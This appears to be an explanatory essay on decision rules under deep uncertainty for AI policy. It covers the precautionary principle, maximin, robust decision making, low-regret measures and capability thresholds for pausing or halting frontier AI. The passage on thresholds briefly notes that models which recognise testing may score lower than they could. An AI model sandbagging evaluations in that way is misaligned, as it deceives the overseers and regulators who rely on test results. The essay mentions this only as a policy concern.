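The widely used precautionary principle changes the default. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of environmentalists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which considers how the principle applies to existential threats from AI, says the principle began in environmental protection and has since spread to public health and dangerous technologies.

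The best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it forbids everything. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, gives the example of drug testing. Long trials protect people from unsafe drugs but deprive others of drugs that would have saved them, so both strict and lax rules create a risk of death. A ban on nuclear power similarly makes a country more likely to burn coal.

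Sunstein adds that the expense of a rule can itself cause deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. He cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs, and says researchers dispute the connection. At one death per $15 million, a loss of $400 billion in output, the middle estimate for a year without stronger AI, would lead to about 27,000 deaths. Someone who follows the strong version literally could therefore neither build stronger AI nor stop others from building it.

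Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, rejects most of the replies that the principle's defenders have given. One reply is to apply the principle only to threats that meet some standard of evidence, but the harm from a precaution may meet the same standard. Another is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but a government that imposes a rule is also acting, so it can cause harm too.

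Steel's own answer is proportionality, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* divides into two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not advise against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution when several would work. Suppose the principle requires action against any catastrophe with a credible mechanism. A short pause would probably meet the consistency requirement, but a halt that required a world government with unlimited powers might not, because such a government could become a permanent dictatorship.

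The review objects that Steel never makes clear what counts as catastrophic. He classes climate change as potentially catastrophic, because it could severely harm many millions of people, but not a carbon tax that lowers world output by 1–3.5%. By his standard, a long halt to AI development would itself be a catastrophe if stronger models would prevent 20 million deaths a year, the high estimate, but not if they would prevent almost none. Proportionality avoids the contradiction, but people who apply it still have to estimate the losses a halt would cause.

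### When does avoiding the worst case make sense?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on conditions proposed by John Rawls, restricts the principle to cases where maximin is reasonable. He imagines a choice between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second. Gardiner's conditions are listed below, along with Steel's requirement that the precaution actually prevent the catastrophe.

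| Condition | Does a halt to frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Largely, though people may accept a range |
| The worst outcome is unacceptable | Yes |
| The threat is realistic | Probably, since many AI researchers take it seriously |
| People care little about what they give up | Only if success would add little to today's AI |
| The precaution prevents the catastrophe | Only if every capable country takes part |

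The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because someone with a disease that stronger AI might cure is not content with the world as it is, even if a healthy young person might be. The fifth is not met when a company or country halts alone.

Critics also call Gardiner's version trivial, because almost any rule leads to the same choice when his conditions hold. If success in the running example were worth 101 instead of 150, minimax regret and equal weights would favour the halt too, and so would expected value at any probability above 1%. Steel says such cases therefore give no guidance on what to do when a precaution means giving up a lot.

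Sunstein is more sympathetic to maximin in his 2024 article than he was to precaution in 2002. He rejects the common charge that maximin implies infinite risk aversion, because the charge assumes people know the probabilities. But he points out that a society facing twenty possible catastrophes could spend everything it has on eliminating the first and have nothing left for the other nineteen, or for more ordinary dangers that are almost certain to occur.

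Sunstein suggests asking how much worse one worst case is than another, and how much people lose by avoiding it. A regulator can often answer both questions without probabilities. For AI, the worst case is extinction, but Sunstein says that eliminating that risk would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health and wealth, so he offers no simple rule. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. That supports strong measures on AI, but it doesn't settle whether they should include a halt.

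Philosophers also disagree about whether the precautionary principle is logically coherent. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends earlier proofs by Martin Peterson that some precise versions of the principle conflict with other standards for good decisions. Boyer-Kassem (2017) defends the principle against Peterson's charge in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. A proof about some versions may not apply to others, so a government that relies on the principle needs to say which version it means.

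### Policies that work in many scenarios

Analysts use robust decision making to find a policy that does acceptably well in many possible futures, rather than the best policy. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method at RAND, an American research institute. Analysts run a proposed policy through a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to deal with them and run it again.

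Planners have used the method mostly for water and climate. In a study of the Colorado River, RAND analysts found that Lake Mead's supply was in danger when the river's average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Water managers can watch for those conditions without agreeing on a climate forecast.

In the running example, suppose the probability of catastrophe could be 2%, 10%, 30% or 50%, and success could be worth 110, 150 or 300. The test could be the one above or a weak one that flags 30% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 scenarios. Suppose also that people who test always obey the result. A policy counts as acceptable in a scenario if its expected value is within 15% of the best policy's.

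| Policy | Acceptable in | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 18 of 24 | Risk of 50% unless success is worth 300; risk of 30% if success is worth 110 |
| Halt | 11 of 24 | Whenever success is worth 300, and usually when it is worth 150 and the risk is 30% or less |
| Pause and test | 21 of 24 | Weak test, with a high risk and a success worth 110 or 150 |

The pause fails in only three scenarios, all involving the weak test. The analyst could therefore change the policy so that developers first check the test on models they have deliberately made dangerous and, if it is weak, extend the pause to improve it. If the extension costs another 4 and makes the test as good as the better one, the new policy is acceptable in 23 of the 24 scenarios. It fails only when the risk is 50%, success is worth 110 and the test was weak to begin with.

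A policy's score depends on the choice of scenarios and cutoff. Adding ten scenarios with a risk below 1% would raise the score for advancing, and a cutoff stricter than 15% would lower the score for pausing. People who use robust decision making therefore treat the list of failures as more informative than the score. They ask whether the conditions behind a failure are likely enough to worry about. That still requires a judgment about probability, but an easier one than estimating how likely every future is.

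Some published work on AI already uses parts of the method. Gan looked for promises a government could keep under a range of assumptions about how fast safety would progress. Jones ran his model of safety spending 10 million times but mainly reported averages. A robust analysis would focus on the runs where his recommended spending turned out badly, such as those where money did little to reduce the risk.

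### Measures that are cheap if the danger is small

Another approach is to start with measures people would hardly regret if the risk turned out to be low. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assess the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they still recommend preparing for the automation of AI research.

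They list five criteria. A measure should:

- apply only to work that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- be cheap or useful even if the danger never appears
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse.

One recommendation is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. At $10 million per statistical life, that spending is worthwhile if it prevents about eight deaths a year or, with about 8 billion people alive, lowers the yearly probability of human extinction by one in a billion. Nobody could measure such a small change, so the better argument for the budget is that the government would know more about AI whatever the risk turns out to be.

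Another is to develop ways for countries to check how others use their chips. Fist and colleagues say that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people work on this. In the running example with a rival, a halt at a 40% probability of catastrophe gains 1 if the rival has a 90% chance of building the system anyway, and 5 if that chance is 50%. Suppose better verification would lower the rival's chance from 90% to 50%, but there is only a 5% chance that countries will ever want such a halt. The research is still worth 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 0.2, or more than two months of benefits from stronger AI in the fifty-year version of the example.

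Seven of the 23 measures aim to extend the US lead over China, including securing enough electricity for AI and making sure that companies can build data centres. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger could regret those a great deal. Someone must also still decide whether to advance, because the measures only keep that choice open. If a dangerous system arrives while governments are preparing, society will in effect have chosen to advance, with the largest regret in the table.

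### Thresholds that people can observe

Governments can also decide in advance which observations would lead them to act. The Institute for Progress proposes that experts specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, defences or wider use of existing models. Under this proposal, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

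People who disagree about forecasts might agree on such a threshold, because each expects their own forecast to prove right. In the running example, someone who starts with a 5% probability that the system is dangerous should pause for the better test once that probability passes 12%. This would take an observation about 2.6 times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. To justify an immediate halt when no test is available, the probability must reach one in three, which would take an observation 9.5 times as likely if the system is dangerous. A threshold for a pause can therefore be much easier to reach than one for a halt.

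The pace of progress is hard to measure. In August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. A threshold based on the rate of improvement might have applied under one set of measurements but not the other. By November, METR had found a clear acceleration at Anthropic, but its finding relied partly on internal data that other companies might refuse to share.

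Governments are also slow. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. If a government took 14 months to act after AI crossed a threshold, AI could complete tasks four times as long. If progress were twice as fast, the tasks would be sixteen times as long. A threshold has to be set well below the dangerous level to allow for this delay, which makes false alarms more likely.

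Companies have a reason to stay just under any fixed threshold, and models that recognise when they are being tested may score lower than they could. Using several measures and unannounced inspections would help. An adaptive speed limit, which changes as evidence comes in, does not rely on a single threshold. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that its worst-case guarantee still holds if people can use the extra time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it. Regulators still need their own probability of danger to set the limit.

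### Do these rules hide a probability?

Many economists think that all of these methods bring probabilities back in. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) argues that people reveal a probability whenever they act. Someone who crosses a road has judged that a car is unlikely to hit them, even if they could not give a figure. The same applies to a government that decides to allow or stop AI development.

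In the running example, halting has the highest expected value only if the probability of catastrophe is above about 55%, so a government that follows maximin acts as if catastrophe were more likely than not. A government that pauses acts as if the probability were between 12% and 55%. The Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst payoffs, is even closer to expected value. Giving 60% of the weight to the worst payoff gives the same numbers here as assuming a 60% probability of catastrophe.

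Phillips-Robins also argues that maximin gives no guidance when every option could end in disaster. This applies to frontier AI because people could still use existing systems to cause a catastrophe during a halt, so strictly speaking, advancing, halting and pausing all have the same worst outcome. The usual fix is to ignore far-fetched outcomes, and Hopster says that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on some such limit. But deciding what is far-fetched requires a judgment about probability.

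Sunstein replies that the probabilities implied by people's actions may be worthless. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but nobody would base policy on them. This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty doesn't exist, but it doesn't solve the government's problem. The government must still act, and a 55% probability implied by its choice deserves as much scrutiny as a published one.

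Some economists go further and call it irrational to refuse to use a single probability, because an opponent could offer such a person a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But the person can decline to bet. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the system is dangerous. Someone with a range of 2% to 50% might pay at most 2 for it and sell it for no less than 50. At any price in between they don't trade, so nobody can force a loss on them. Phillips-Robins answers that governments cannot do nothing, because leaving AI alone is also a policy. He is right, but having to choose once does not expose anyone to a guaranteed loss.

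One can also trust the probabilities and still be cautious. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who are pessimistic because they don't know the odds from people who know the odds and still care more about the worst outcomes. A government could accept an estimate of a 10% probability of catastrophe, at which expected value favours advancing, and pause because it isn't willing to gamble everyone's lives at those odds.

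The choice between a single probability and a range matters most to people who think catastrophe is unlikely. If the probability of catastrophe is put at 30%, someone who maximises expected value should pause, and so should someone who uses a range from 2% to 50% and plans for the highest figure. If it is put at 5%, someone who maximises expected value should advance, but someone who cannot rule out 50% and plans for it should still pause.
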